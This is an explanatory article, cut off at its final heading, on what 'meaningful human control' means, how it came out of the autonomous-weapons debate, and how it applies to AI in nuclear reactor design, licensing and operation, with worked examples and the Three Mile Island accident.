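# Meaningful human control in safety-critical systems, and its application to AI in nuclear power and other high-stakes fields

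## What meaningful human control is, and why nuclear power is arguing about it

Meaningful human control means that identifiable people understand a system well enough, and have enough time and authority, to direct its behaviour and answer for it. The idea comes from arguments about autonomous weapons and has since spread to cars, medicine and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). A person's presence is not enough, because someone who confirms whatever the computer proposes may control very little. In nuclear power, the phrase came into public dispute at the end of 2025, over plans to let AI help design, license and run reactors.

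### The December 2025 presentation

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) held its first symposium on AI and nuclear energy in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium* lists 252 registered organisations, including 23 nuclear operators, 13 AI and technology companies and 29 regulatory bodies. The regulators would have to approve whatever the speakers proposed.

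One speaker was Rian Bahran, Deputy Assistant Secretary for Nuclear Reactors at the US Department of Energy (DOE). 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reported on his talk the next day. In design, Bahran said, AI would explore possible reactors, draw 3D models and carry out failure mode analysis (working out how each part can fail and what follows) "with minimal human intervention". He added, "But of course, with humans in the loop." In licensing, AI would speed up approval. In operation, "digital twins", which are software models of a plant fed with its live data, would spot small deviations early and recommend what to do about them. One slide gave a figure of less than 5% "human intervention during normal operations".

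Heidy Khlaaf, head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, told 404 Media that the slides were "quite concerning". She thought AI-generated safety analysis and licensing, together with the 5% aspiration, amounted to a concerted effort to move away from humans in the loop. She called this unheard of compared with other safety-critical fields, which "typically emphasize meaningful human control". Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist who was in the room, worried that small AI mistakes could cascade into a serious accident, and that people could lose the know-how and safety culture they need to act when they have to.

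It is hard to tell how far the two sides disagree. Khlaaf also spoke of "the elimination of human intervention", which goes further than the slide, since the slide gave a figure of 5% rather than zero and covered only "normal operations", not accidents. Bahran's reassurance about humans in the loop concerned the design tools, not the control room. The 5% is also hard to interpret because the published account does not say what it is a percentage of. It might mean working hours, control actions or decisions, and each would describe a very different plant. A crew that rarely intervenes could still have excellent control of a reactor if it understands the reactor and can stop it, while a crew that approves every step could have almost none.

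DOE's later wording does not clear this up. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* aims to use AI in reactor projects from design through licensing and construction to operation, all "with human-in-the-loop workflows". It also aims to make projects at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half. The same phrase appears in Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026), which announced a $60 million award over three years, subject to appropriations, for a project called Prometheus. Yet the laboratory's slides *AI for Nuclear Energy Applications* (Ritter, 2025) describe the goal as autonomous and remote reactor operation, and end with AI-designed reactors that autonomously power AI data centres. A reactor cannot easily be both autonomous and "human-in-the-loop"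 if the latter has its strict meaning, that the machine waits for a person's approval. More probably, the phrase is used loosely to mean that people are involved somewhere.

The two halves of the plan are also at different stages. Autonomous operation of power reactors is still a goal, but AI drafting of safety documents has begun. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (2026) describes a test in which an AI tool turned an existing safety analysis into a 208-page document in the form of a US licence application. The tool took one day, compared with the four to six weeks a team would normally need, and an expert then evaluated the result. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* report that nearly all 94 US reactors were offered AI tools this year and that most accepted,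 though the product it names is a virtual assistant, not a system that moves control rods.

### The basic vocabulary

Much of the confusion comes from words that specialists use more narrowly than other people do. The table sets out the main ones, with a fairground ride as the example throughout.

| Term | Meaning | On a fairground ride |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical system | A system whose failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage the environment | The ride, which can kill its riders if it fails at speed |
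| Hazard | Something that could cause harm | A lap bar that could spring open |
| Safety analysis | The work of finding what can go wrong in a plant, how likely and how bad it is, and what prevents or limits it | An engineer works out how the latch on the bar can break, how often, and whether a second latch would hold |
| Safety case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment | The file arguing that the ride is safe for riders above a certain height in winds below a certain speed, with the test results |
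| Licensee | The organisation that holds the licence for a nuclear facility and is responsible for its safety | The nearest equivalent is the park that holds the permit |
| Regulator | The public body that sets safety requirements, inspects, and can refuse permission | The inspectorate that can close the ride |
| Human in the loop | The system cannot act until a person approves | The ride stays still until the attendant presses "start" |
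| Human on the loop | The system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene | The ride starts and stops on a timer; the attendant watches, with a stop button |
| Human out of the loop | The system acts by itself and no person is in a position to intervene | The ride runs on its timer with nobody there |

The three "loop" terms describe where a person stands in relation to the machine, not whether the person is good at the job or has the means to do it. An attendant who is only on the loop, but watches closely and knows what a loose latch looks like, may well protect riders better than one who is in the loop and presses "start" six hundred times a day without glancing at the lap bars.

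A safety case is an argument built on safety analysis. *Safety cases*, the guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), defines it as "a structured argument, supported by evidence, to justify nuclear safety" at each stage of an installation's life. The new guide replaces two older ones, according to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026). ONR hopes it will return safety cases to their original purpose as working documents that people on site use, instead of paperwork for the regulator. In the US, licence applications include safety analysis reports.

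In the IAEA's glossary, "operator" normally means the organisation responsible for safety, which for a licensed plant is usually the licensee. The glossary warns against confusing this organisation with the control room staff. British documents also use "dutyholder" for the responsible organisation. A sentence such as "the operator remains in control" could therefore refer to the company or to someone in the control room, and could be true of only one of them.

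### Where the phrase comes from

Article 36, a British group that campaigns to prevent harm from weapons, coined the term "meaningful human control", according to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. The founding text, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), took up a British defence minister's promise to the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems would "always be under human control". Article 36 welcomed the promise, which by implication ruled out fully autonomous weapons, but complained that the government had not spelled out what human control required. Somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, and the group thought that alone was clearly not enough. It also pointed to a 2011 doctrine note in which the Ministry of Defence described letting an unmanned aircraft fire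 based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step" that could be lawful.

Hence the adjective. Article 36 listed three minimum requirements for control over an attack:

- Information: the human operator and the planners know the target area, the aims of the mission, the likely effects of the weapon, and why the system has suggested this particular object as a target.
- Action: a person has to do something positive to start the attack.
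- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for what happens.

All of this had to hold for each individual attack. The group held that human control stops being meaningful if a system carries out several attacks at once and each one needs timely thought about its target and context. Two years later, Article 36 (2015) put the same idea more plainly, saying that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them.

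The phrase spread quickly. In November 2013, Article 36 asked diplomats in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) at what point human control over a weapon stops being meaningful. According to UNIDIR, many states at the UN expert meeting of May 2014 welcomed the concept as a basis for discussion, while others wanted more work on it. By April 2016, Human Rights Watch was using the phrase in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) to define the weapons it opposed, which were those that would select and engage targets without such control.

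The idea then spread to civilian fields. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes its use in automated driving, medical diagnosis and AI governance generally. Two philosophers, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, helped it spread by proposing in 2018 the two conditions now known as tracking and tracing. Liu and Xu also concede that no definition is universally accepted, and that people who agree on the ideal still don't agree on how to put it into practice.

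The difficulty behind this is that a definition strict enough to rule out rubber-stamp approval may also rule out automatic systems that nobody objects to. The problem was noticed early, and UNIDIR cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who noted that large numbers of existing and uncontroversial weapons would fail one proposed set of minimum standards. Nuclear plants have many automatic protection systems that act without human approval, so a test that only counted approvals would wrongly fail them too. Khlaaf's appeal to other fields therefore cannot be an appeal to one settled standard. Whether aviation or medicine emphasises meaningful human control depends on what their rules require people to do, whatever term they use.

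### Control of the machine, control of the analysis, and responsibility

UNIDIR asked what "meaningful human control" is control over, and the question applies well beyond weapons. In nuclear power, the phrase can mean control over the reactor or over the analysis used to show that the reactor is safe. People often confuse both with the separate question of who is accountable for an accident.

**Operating control**, the subject of the 5% slide, is control of a machine while it runs. In a reactor, the crew on shift exercises it over seconds, minutes and hours. The test is whether the crew can see and understand what the plant is doing, has time to act, and may act without asking permission.

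**Control of the analysis** belongs to engineers and reviewers, who exercise it over months, before the plant starts and again whenever someone modifies it. Their work reaches the control room through the safety case, which under ONR's guide identifies the operating limits, the maintenance and testing requirements, and the basis for operating instructions. Good operating control therefore cannot make up for a bad analysis. If an analysis sets a temperature limit too high, a well-trained, alert crew will keep the reactor below that limit all day and believe it is safe. The crew has done nothing wrong and cannot see the mistake from the control room.

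Some people in the weapons debate held that humans can exercise enough control through design, by making sure that a system works reliably and predictably, without a person involved in each decision. This is a reasonable view for a protective system that has to act faster than people can. But human control then depends entirely on the analysis of the system, because the engineers' understanding is the only human understanding that counts. It would be odd to hand both the analysis and the decisions over to machines, justifying each by saying that people still control the other.

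Bahran's remark about humans in the loop belongs here because failure mode analysis is part of safety analysis. Most of what AI already does in the field belongs here too. For a document, unlike a reactor, "human in the loop" means that a person approves the text before it goes anywhere. The value of that approval depends on whether the person was able to form their own judgement of the text. ONR's guide contains similar expectations. A safety case should be open about where and how AI contributed, including to drafting and analysis, and the dutyholder should exercise appropriate oversight of the material. To own the case, the dutyholder needs to understand its assumptions and limits and have the technical capability to understand work that others produced. The guide is written for inspectors and leaves them to interpret "appropriate".

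Guerra's worry about lost know-how applies to both kinds of control. Crews who seldom operate a plant may forget how, and engineers who seldom write analyses may lose the ability to tell a sound analysis from one that only looks sound.

**Responsibility** is about who must answer to a court, a regulator or the public when something goes wrong. The law can settle much of this in advance, and in nuclear power it often does. ONR notes that a company may give an employee the title of "safety case owner", but the legal responsibility to produce an adequate case stays with the dutyholder. This stops a licensee from blaming its software supplier, but it does not show that anyone at the licensee understood the software's output. A company can be fully liable for an analysis that none of its staff could explain, and a shift operator can take the blame for an event that she had four seconds to prevent.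 Article 36 listed accountability next to information and action because a named person who answers for an outcome does not control it if they lack the knowledge or the means to change it.

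## Stating the conditions: what a person must be able to know and do

Article 36's demand for a positive human action before each attack does not suit a reactor with automatic protection. Two American defence analysts, Horowitz and Scharre (2015), arrived at broader conditions in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* by looking at weapons that armed forces already used without much controversy. They began with the example of a person who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. This plainly fails as meaningful control because the person fires every shot without deciding anything.

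A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds. Horowitz and Scharre still count this as control, because the pilot weighs the sensor data against what they know of the weapon and the situation. They also accept the automatic defences that at least 30 countries use against incoming missiles, where nobody approves each shot. People control those by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to switch the system on, and watching so that they can switch it off. From such cases they drew three components:

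- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Designers have built and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, so that control is effective.

A weakness of the method is that a definition drawn from accepted practice will rarely show that an accepted practice lacks control. An inspector needs to be able to make that finding.

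### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, began with what makes people responsible for ordinary actions. They drew on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have causes like everything else. On this theory, a responsible person has "guidance control", which has two parts.

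One part of control is that the process behind the action responds to reasons. Given a strong reason to act differently, the process would lead the person to recognise that reason and act on it across a fairly broad range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who sees that someone in the street needs help, but cannot go outside, fails this test. The other part is ownership, which means that the person accepts the process as their own, knowing that it affects the world and that others may judge them for it. A brainwashed person fails this second test, but someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin passes, because they chose to rely on the coin and cannot blame it afterwards.

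Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then treat a machine as part of the process through which people act. They adapt responsiveness to reasons into a condition they call *tracking*, and ownership into one they call *tracing*.

A system meets the tracking condition if it demonstrably responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between the person and the effect. The idea of "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and whether a system tracks something depends on what it would do if things were different. For example, a system that has to detect whether children are present at a target would have to report them if they were there and report their absence if they were not. Its behaviour must also follow the reasons of the people it serves, so that it would act differently if those reasons changed.

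Good test results do not establish that a program is tracking the right thing. In one of their examples, a program learns to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and gets every new picture right. But it is detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would label a husky in the snow as a wolf, and only a test that separates wolves from snow would reveal the problem.

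The reasons can be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers, not only those of the person nearest the system. An automated car, for example, should follow the traffic rules even if its driver interprets them differently. A system under meaningful human control can therefore act against its user's wishes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present the two conditions as necessary for control, but they do not consider control sufficient for good conduct. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, they regard the weapon as under control and the commander as culpable.

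Tracing requires that at least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately blame them for its effects. The analogy is with a drunk driver, who is incapable at the moment of the crash but responsible because of an earlier choice to drink before driving. A person can therefore exercise control through decisions made well before an event, even if they are nowhere near it when it happens.

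The requirement that one person has both kinds of understanding is the most useful part for an assessor. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find no meaningful control in this case, because no individual both knows the limits and accepts responsibility. The same could easily happen between a software supplier that knows where its model fails and a licensee's engineer who signs the result.

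### From conditions to design

Neither condition tells an engineer what to build. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, a mostly Delft-based group that included van den Hoven, proposed four properties to fill the gap:

- *A stated moral domain.* Designers define the situations in which the system can work and those in which it ought to, and keep it inside both boundaries. People may conclude that some uses are unacceptable altogether.
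- *Compatible pictures of the situation.* People and machine have matching representations of the task, of each other's limits and of who is doing what. A driver who believes the car is steering, in a car set up on the assumption that the driver is, shows the danger.
- *Ability and authority to match responsibility.* People can act on the responsibility they carry.
- *Links between machine actions and human decisions.* Those who make morally significant decisions know that they are responsible for them, and an investigator can work back from any outcome to the decisions behind it.

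The matching of ability, authority and responsibility comes from earlier work on human-machine systems and amounts to an inequality:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be held responsible only for decisions they have the authority to make, and should have authority only over decisions they are able to make. Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. If a car warns its driver only at the last second, the driver still has the authority to act but no time to use it. Likewise, a manager with the final word on hiring has little ability to exercise that authority if they merely sign off on the software's recommendations.

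Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed these properties through structured discussion among themselves and illustrated them with two invented scenarios, an automated car and a hiring tool. The properties are reasoned proposals, and no trial has shown that following them gives teams better control.

### What EU law asks for

The European Union's AI Act turns some of this into law. Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that the Act defines by use. The consolidated text of July 2026, as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires suppliers to deliver such a system in a form that enables the people assigned to oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

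- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking other evidence
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

This is close to what the philosophers and engineers wanted, with two omissions. None of the five mentions time, and Article 14 does not require the people assigned oversight to answer for the outcome, or to know that they will. Article 26(2), as the guide *EU AI Act human oversight* explains, makes the organisation using the system responsible for the overseers' competence, training, authority and support.

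Article 14 requires a human in the loop, in the strict sense, only for remote biometric identification, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Even there, it allows exceptions for policing and border control. For other uses, a person who watches the system and can stop it may be enough.

None of this applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 amending law, postponed it. *Article 14* in the AI Act Documents collection now lists the start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I.

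Whether the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will apply at a nuclear plant depends on what the AI does there. Annex III includes safety components in the supply of electricity, which *Recital 55* describes as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety. That wording does not exempt nuclear electricity, so an AI system that helped to shut down a power reactor would seem to be covered. This is an inference, and none of the examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* is a nuclear plant. According to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act*, the Act also takes its definition of critical infrastructure from a separate directive on critical entities, so a licensee would have to check how that directive treats nuclear plants.

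Most of the AI that nuclear companies use today is probably outside Annex III. The Commission's draft guidelines, which McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls "a narrow gateway", exclude predictive maintenance. They also exclude a tool that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage, partly because it only informs the staff who decide. By the same reasoning, a virtual assistant or a program that drafts safety analysis has no direct safety function. The line is thin, though, because the guidelines' examples include an anomaly detector that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdown but exclude another whose findings an operator checks.

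### A checklist

Five items cover the human side of these sources.

| Item | What to establish | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The person can explain what the system does, where it fails, and what its output means in this case | Tracing; Article 14 |
| Time | The person can reach a judgement before the decision takes effect | "Ability" in Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues |
| Authority | The person may refuse, override or stop without asking permission | The inequality; Article 14 |
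| Means to intervene | A working control exists, and using it leaves the system in a safe state | Article 14 |
| Named responsibility | An identified person answers for the decision and knows it | Tracing; the links in Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues |

The assessor should apply the list to each decision rather than to the machine as a whole, because a single machine usually involves several human decisions, made by different people at different times. For each decision, one person, or a small team that really works together, must satisfy all five items. If the items are scattered through an organisation, no one satisfies them all, as with the programmers and commanders.

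The list leaves out tracking because tracking concerns the machine. It needs its own evidence, since even a skilled overseer cannot make a system that detects snow recognise wolves. That evidence could come from tests in conditions chosen to separate the right signal from whatever usually accompanies it.

Nor does the list include approval. Two cases show why.

Suppose a protection system automatically shuts a reactor down when a temperature passes a set limit. Nobody approves the shutdown, but people make other decisions that affect when it happens. Engineers chose the limit over months, knowing the physics and the system, with authority to set it differently and a licensee that answers for the result. The crew on shift decides whether to shut the reactor down earlier by hand if they dislike what they see. Each decision can satisfy all five items. The system tracks the engineers' reasons,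 and it should continue to do so when an operator would prefer to keep generating power.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point more generally. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. When shutdown is automatic, the crew gives up control over when the reactor shuts down, but the people running the plant keep control over whether the fuel overheats. Requiring the crew's approval would restore their control over the timing but endanger the plant's control over overheating.

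Control over the shutdown depends on these conditions. If the engineers who chose the limit have retired and nobody left at the plant can explain it, the plant has lost the required knowledge, even though the hardware works as before. If people can bypass the system undetected, the plant has lost named responsibility too.

Suppose software proposes rulings on benefit claims, and none takes effect until a clerk clicks "approve". This puts a human in the loop in the strictest sense. The clerk is trained, she may reject any proposal, the reject button works, and her name is on every ruling. But she approves 300 an hour, which leaves 12 seconds for each. If a proper check takes three minutes, she can do only 20 an hour, so, like the person with the light bulb, she approves at least 280 of the 300 without checking them properly.

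Better training or reminders about automation bias would not give her enough time to check every claim. That would take 15 clerks. Alternatively, the employer could let the software settle the simpler claims alone and send her 20 difficult ones an hour. She would approve far fewer decisions but have control over more than she does now. Control over the other 280 would then depend on whoever decided which claims were simple, and the assessor would have to ask that person the five questions.

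### Objections

Lawyers tend to complain that the phrase is too vague to enforce. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook wants a meaningful human control standard for weapons but calls it "useless, and potentially harmful" unless refined, and proposes a three-factor test. Horowitz and Scharre worried that the phrase could become a platitude that only seems to settle the matter. The complaint is fair against the phrase alone. It also partly applies to the tracking condition, because people can agree that a system must respond to the relevant reasons and still disagree about which reasons are relevant. Much of the checklist is more concrete. An inspector can count the seconds per decision, try the stop control, and ask an engineer to explain a limit. Each field will still need a rule for how much time or understanding is enough, as it does for most safety requirements.

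A deeper objection is that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines this as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that if a machine's behaviour comes from what it has learned, neither its maker nor its operator can predict it well enough to be fairly blamed. In 2007, Robert Sparrow considered who could be held responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. He argued that the programmer did not choose the act, the commander did not order it, and punishing the machine makes no sense.

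Tracing can still assign responsibility to whoever deploys a system knowing that its behaviour is unpredictable, because that person, like the one who tosses the coin, chose to rely on it. This works well when the deployer did know, but badly when the supplier exaggerated or when nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm. The law can still hold someone liable in those cases, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves warn that legal blame without the matching knowledge and opportunity may be unfair and hard to enforce. Some systems therefore do leave a responsibility gap, which in a safety-critical setting is a reason to keep them out of the role, or at least to stop them learning once people have tested them.

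The opposite problem is blaming someone too easily. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for the way the nearest human in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash. The crumple zone protects the driver, but she argued that the human protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where control room staff took much of the blame after working with misleading instruments. The clerk is in the same position, because her name is on 280 rulings an hour that she hasn't examined.

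The inequality is a direct answer because it forbids responsibility that exceeds authority or ability. But it binds designers, and the people who assign blame after an accident may not know about it. Oversight rules can even make matters worse for the overseer. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out that, if an AI system causes harm, it will matter how far the person assigned to oversight followed the instructions. An employer could therefore write thorough instructions, allow only 12 seconds to follow them, and defend itself later by saying that the overseer didn't comply. For this reason, an assessor should tick "named responsibility" last, and only for someone who has passed the other four items.

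In a 2022 study of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green argued that people mostly cannot do the overseeing these policies expect. This claim depends on experiments about how well people catch machine errors. He also argued that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look legitimate. An agency can adopt a dubious tool, assign a person to oversee it, and treat the question of whether to use it at all as settled. Green wanted agencies to justify the tool first, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before relying on it.

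The AI Act partly addresses this, since Article 14 adds oversight to the Act's other requirements, particularly for risks that remain after those requirements are applied. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also leave room for deciding that a use is unacceptable. Yet in the Commission's draft examples, the outage-warning tool falls outside the high-risk rules partly because a control room operator makes the decision. The operator's presence thus helps remove the duty to ensure that the operator can oversee the tool, which is the pattern Green described. An organisation that wants to avoid this has to be willing to reject a use after working through the checklist and, before relying on its overseers, to measure whether they catch errors.

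## Dividing the work between people and machines in a reactor

An assessor can apply the checklist only after someone has decided which jobs people will do. Engineers call this design decision *function allocation*, and it assigns each task to people, machines or both. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a guide called NUREG-0711, whose third revision dates from 2012, to review how reactor applicants made the decision.

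### The procedure

The guide's method comes down to four steps, which designers repeat as the design changes.

1. *List the functions.* Designers start from the plant's two goals, which are to protect the public and to generate power, and break each one down. One branch in NUREG-0711 starts at "ensure safety" and runs through removing heat from the reactor to the pressure relief system, ending at a single relief valve. For each major function, the applicant states which readings show that the function is needed, that it is operating, that it is achieving its purpose, and that it can stop.
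2. *Ask what each function demands.* Very short response times, constant repetition and very precise control favour a machine. A need for knowledge and judgement favours a person. Designers also weigh cost, technical feasibility and what went wrong at earlier plants.
3. *Assign it, and record why.* If something must happen within seconds of a pump stopping, for example, the designer should probably automate it, because operators are unlikely to recognise the problem and act in that time.
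4. *Test whether people can do the job that remains.* For each human task, analysts estimate the time and workload, the number of people, and the information and controls they need.

Automating a task creates new work, since someone now has to monitor the machine, notice when it fails and take over. NUREG-0711 tells reviewers to count these duties as part of the human role. They must also look at the role as a whole, because assignments that each look reasonable may add up to a job nobody can do. Too little work is also a problem, so a designer may give people a task that a machine could perform, to keep them familiar with the plant or prevent boredom.

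The applicant should keep the allocation of work between people and machines up to date until the plant is decommissioned, because later modifications can make it unsuitable. For example, a new controller might take over several systems that operators used to control separately. If that controller fails, an operator who once dealt with one failed system might face three at once.

### Levels of automation

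Step 3 usually divides the work between a person and a machine instead of giving it all to one. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its choice if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it. At level 10 the computer decides everything and may not tell anyone. NRC reviewers use five coarser categories, which the table roughly matches to the older scale.

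| Category in NUREG-0711 | Who does what | Nearest level, Sheridan and Verplank |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | A person does it all | 1 |
| Shared operation | The machine handles some parts of the function and a person the rest | No single level |
| Operation by consent | The machine takes over when people direct it to, and they monitor it closely | 5 |
| Operation by exception | The machine runs by itself except in predefined situations that need a person | 6 or 7 |
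| Fully automatic | The machine does it all | 7 to 10 |

Consent corresponds to a human in the loop. Operation by exception puts a human on the loop, provided that someone is watching.

A single number doesn't show which parts of a task are automated, however. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens argued in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) that designers can automate four kinds of work, each to a different level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A plant computer might collect thousands of readings automatically but leave the diagnosis to the crew, while another system starts the emergency pumps without waiting for the crew's approval. Describing this plant only as "highly automated" would leave out the crew's role in diagnosis.

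### Fast events, slow events and the minutes in between

A reactor protection system shuts the reactor down without anyone's approval, typically by dropping neutron-absorbing control rods into the core. This stops the chain reaction in seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, initially about 6% of full power, so the fuel still has to be cooled. Automatic systems usually start that cooling too, and people become involved later, when there is time to think.

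How much time is enough? Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooling pump fails and the fuel will overheat in 20 minutes unless the crew starts another pump. They need 4 minutes to detect the failure, 8 to diagnose it and 5 to act:

20 − (4 + 8 + 5) = 3 minutes of margin

If these times are averages, the design leaves too little margin for slower crews. A crew that takes 12 minutes to make the diagnosis needs 21 minutes in total and starts the pump a minute too late. Designers therefore need both the average and the spread of times from many crews in a simulator, including crews handling other alarms.

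A thin margin can be widened without full automation. A clearer alarm that cut detection to 1 minute would raise the average margin to 6 minutes, while moving the pump's switch into the control room might cut the action to 1 minute and raise the margin to 7. With both changes, even the slow crew would finish in 14 minutes. A bigger water tank could extend the deadline from 20 minutes to an hour. Diagnosis is harder to speed up. The case for automation is strong when slow crews would still miss the deadline after such improvements and the plant's instruments can identify the event reliably. If the same readings can call for opposite actions, an automatic system may quickly take the wrong one.

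Some countries prefer a fixed rule. German practice is to design plants that need no operator action in the first 30 minutes of an accident. Under that rule, the pump in the example would have to start automatically, however good the crew was.

### Who may touch the controls

Since people keep the slower and less predictable work, the law regulates who may do it. Section 50.54 of the US nuclear regulations lets only licensed operators and senior operators manipulate a reactor's controls, with narrow exceptions such as trainees, according to the NRC's published text. Under Part 55, an individual's licence is valid for one named facility and goes inactive unless the holder works at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, according to eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations.

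Section 50.54 also sets minimum staffing. A site with one reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators per shift while the reactor is running. One senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and another licensed person must be at the controls. NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* shows how literally the agency reads these rules. In April 1994, the operators at the H. B. Robinson plant committed a violation when they all left the area at the controls for 5 to 10 seconds with the reactor at full power. A technical adviser without an operator's license noticed and sent one back. That September, a supervisor at Hope Creek walked into the office next door for about 18 seconds, leaving the control room without an active senior operator.

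Presence is easy to inspect, which is one reason to regulate it so strictly, but it is only part of what control requires.

The same regulations let a licensee, in an emergency, depart from its licence conditions or the operating limits attached to the licence. The departure must be immediately needed to protect the public, and there must be no permitted action that would obviously protect people as well. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that a senior operator is the lowest rank that may approve the step. The senior operator on site can therefore approve it without waiting for headquarters or the regulator. This is a clear case of designers giving a function to people for their judgement, since nobody can program the right response to an accident that no procedure covers.

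### Three Mile Island: authority without information

On 28 March 1979, the crew at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania used their authority to override the automatic systems. The presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny later reconstructed what happened.

At about 4 a.m., the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Without them, the reactor's cooling water could not get rid of its heat, so its pressure rose. Within seconds, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure and the protection system shut down the reactor, both as designed. The valve should have closed about 13 seconds into the event, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped.

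A light on the control panel went out, and the crew took this to mean that the valve had closed. But the light showed only whether the valve was receiving power to open, so it went out when the system sent the signal to close. No instrument on the panel directly showed the valve's position.

After about two minutes, emergency pumps started automatically and pushed water into the reactor, which was the right response to a leak. But no instrument measured the water level in the reactor vessel itself. The crew relied on a gauge that measured the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank that controls the reactor's pressure. Steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into that tank, so its level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had been trained not to let the pressuriser fill up, so within a few minutes they shut off one emergency pump and throttled the flow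 from the other.

The hot pipe beyond the valve was a clue that it was stuck open, but the valve had been leaking for weeks and the crew had got used to high readings there. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, with no way to separate the important ones. Eight minutes in, the crew were also distracted by the discovery that someone had left valves closed on the backup water supply to the steam generators. Another clue came later, when the main coolant pumps began to vibrate because they were pumping steam mixed with water, but the operators turned them off to protect them. The crew stopped the leak after 2 hours and 22 minutes by closing a second valve behind the stuck one. About half of the core eventually melted, though the releases of radioactivity outside the plant were small.

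Kemeny's commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. This could be an argument for removing their authority to turn it off, but a person also worked out what was wrong and closed the second valve, which no automatic system was going to do. The crew had authority, physical controls and over two hours, but they lacked knowledge, and others' decisions about displays and training were much of the reason. Some of the missing knowledge already existed. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in 1977, and an engineer at the company that designed both reactors had urged clear instructions to keep the emergency pumps running, but these had not reached the crew.

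In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, the plant had automated the action but left the analysis to people, and gave them bad information. eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, which covers new commercial plants licensed under the recent Part 53, now addresses this problem by requiring direct indication of whether relief and safety valves are open or closed.

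### What changes when the controller learns

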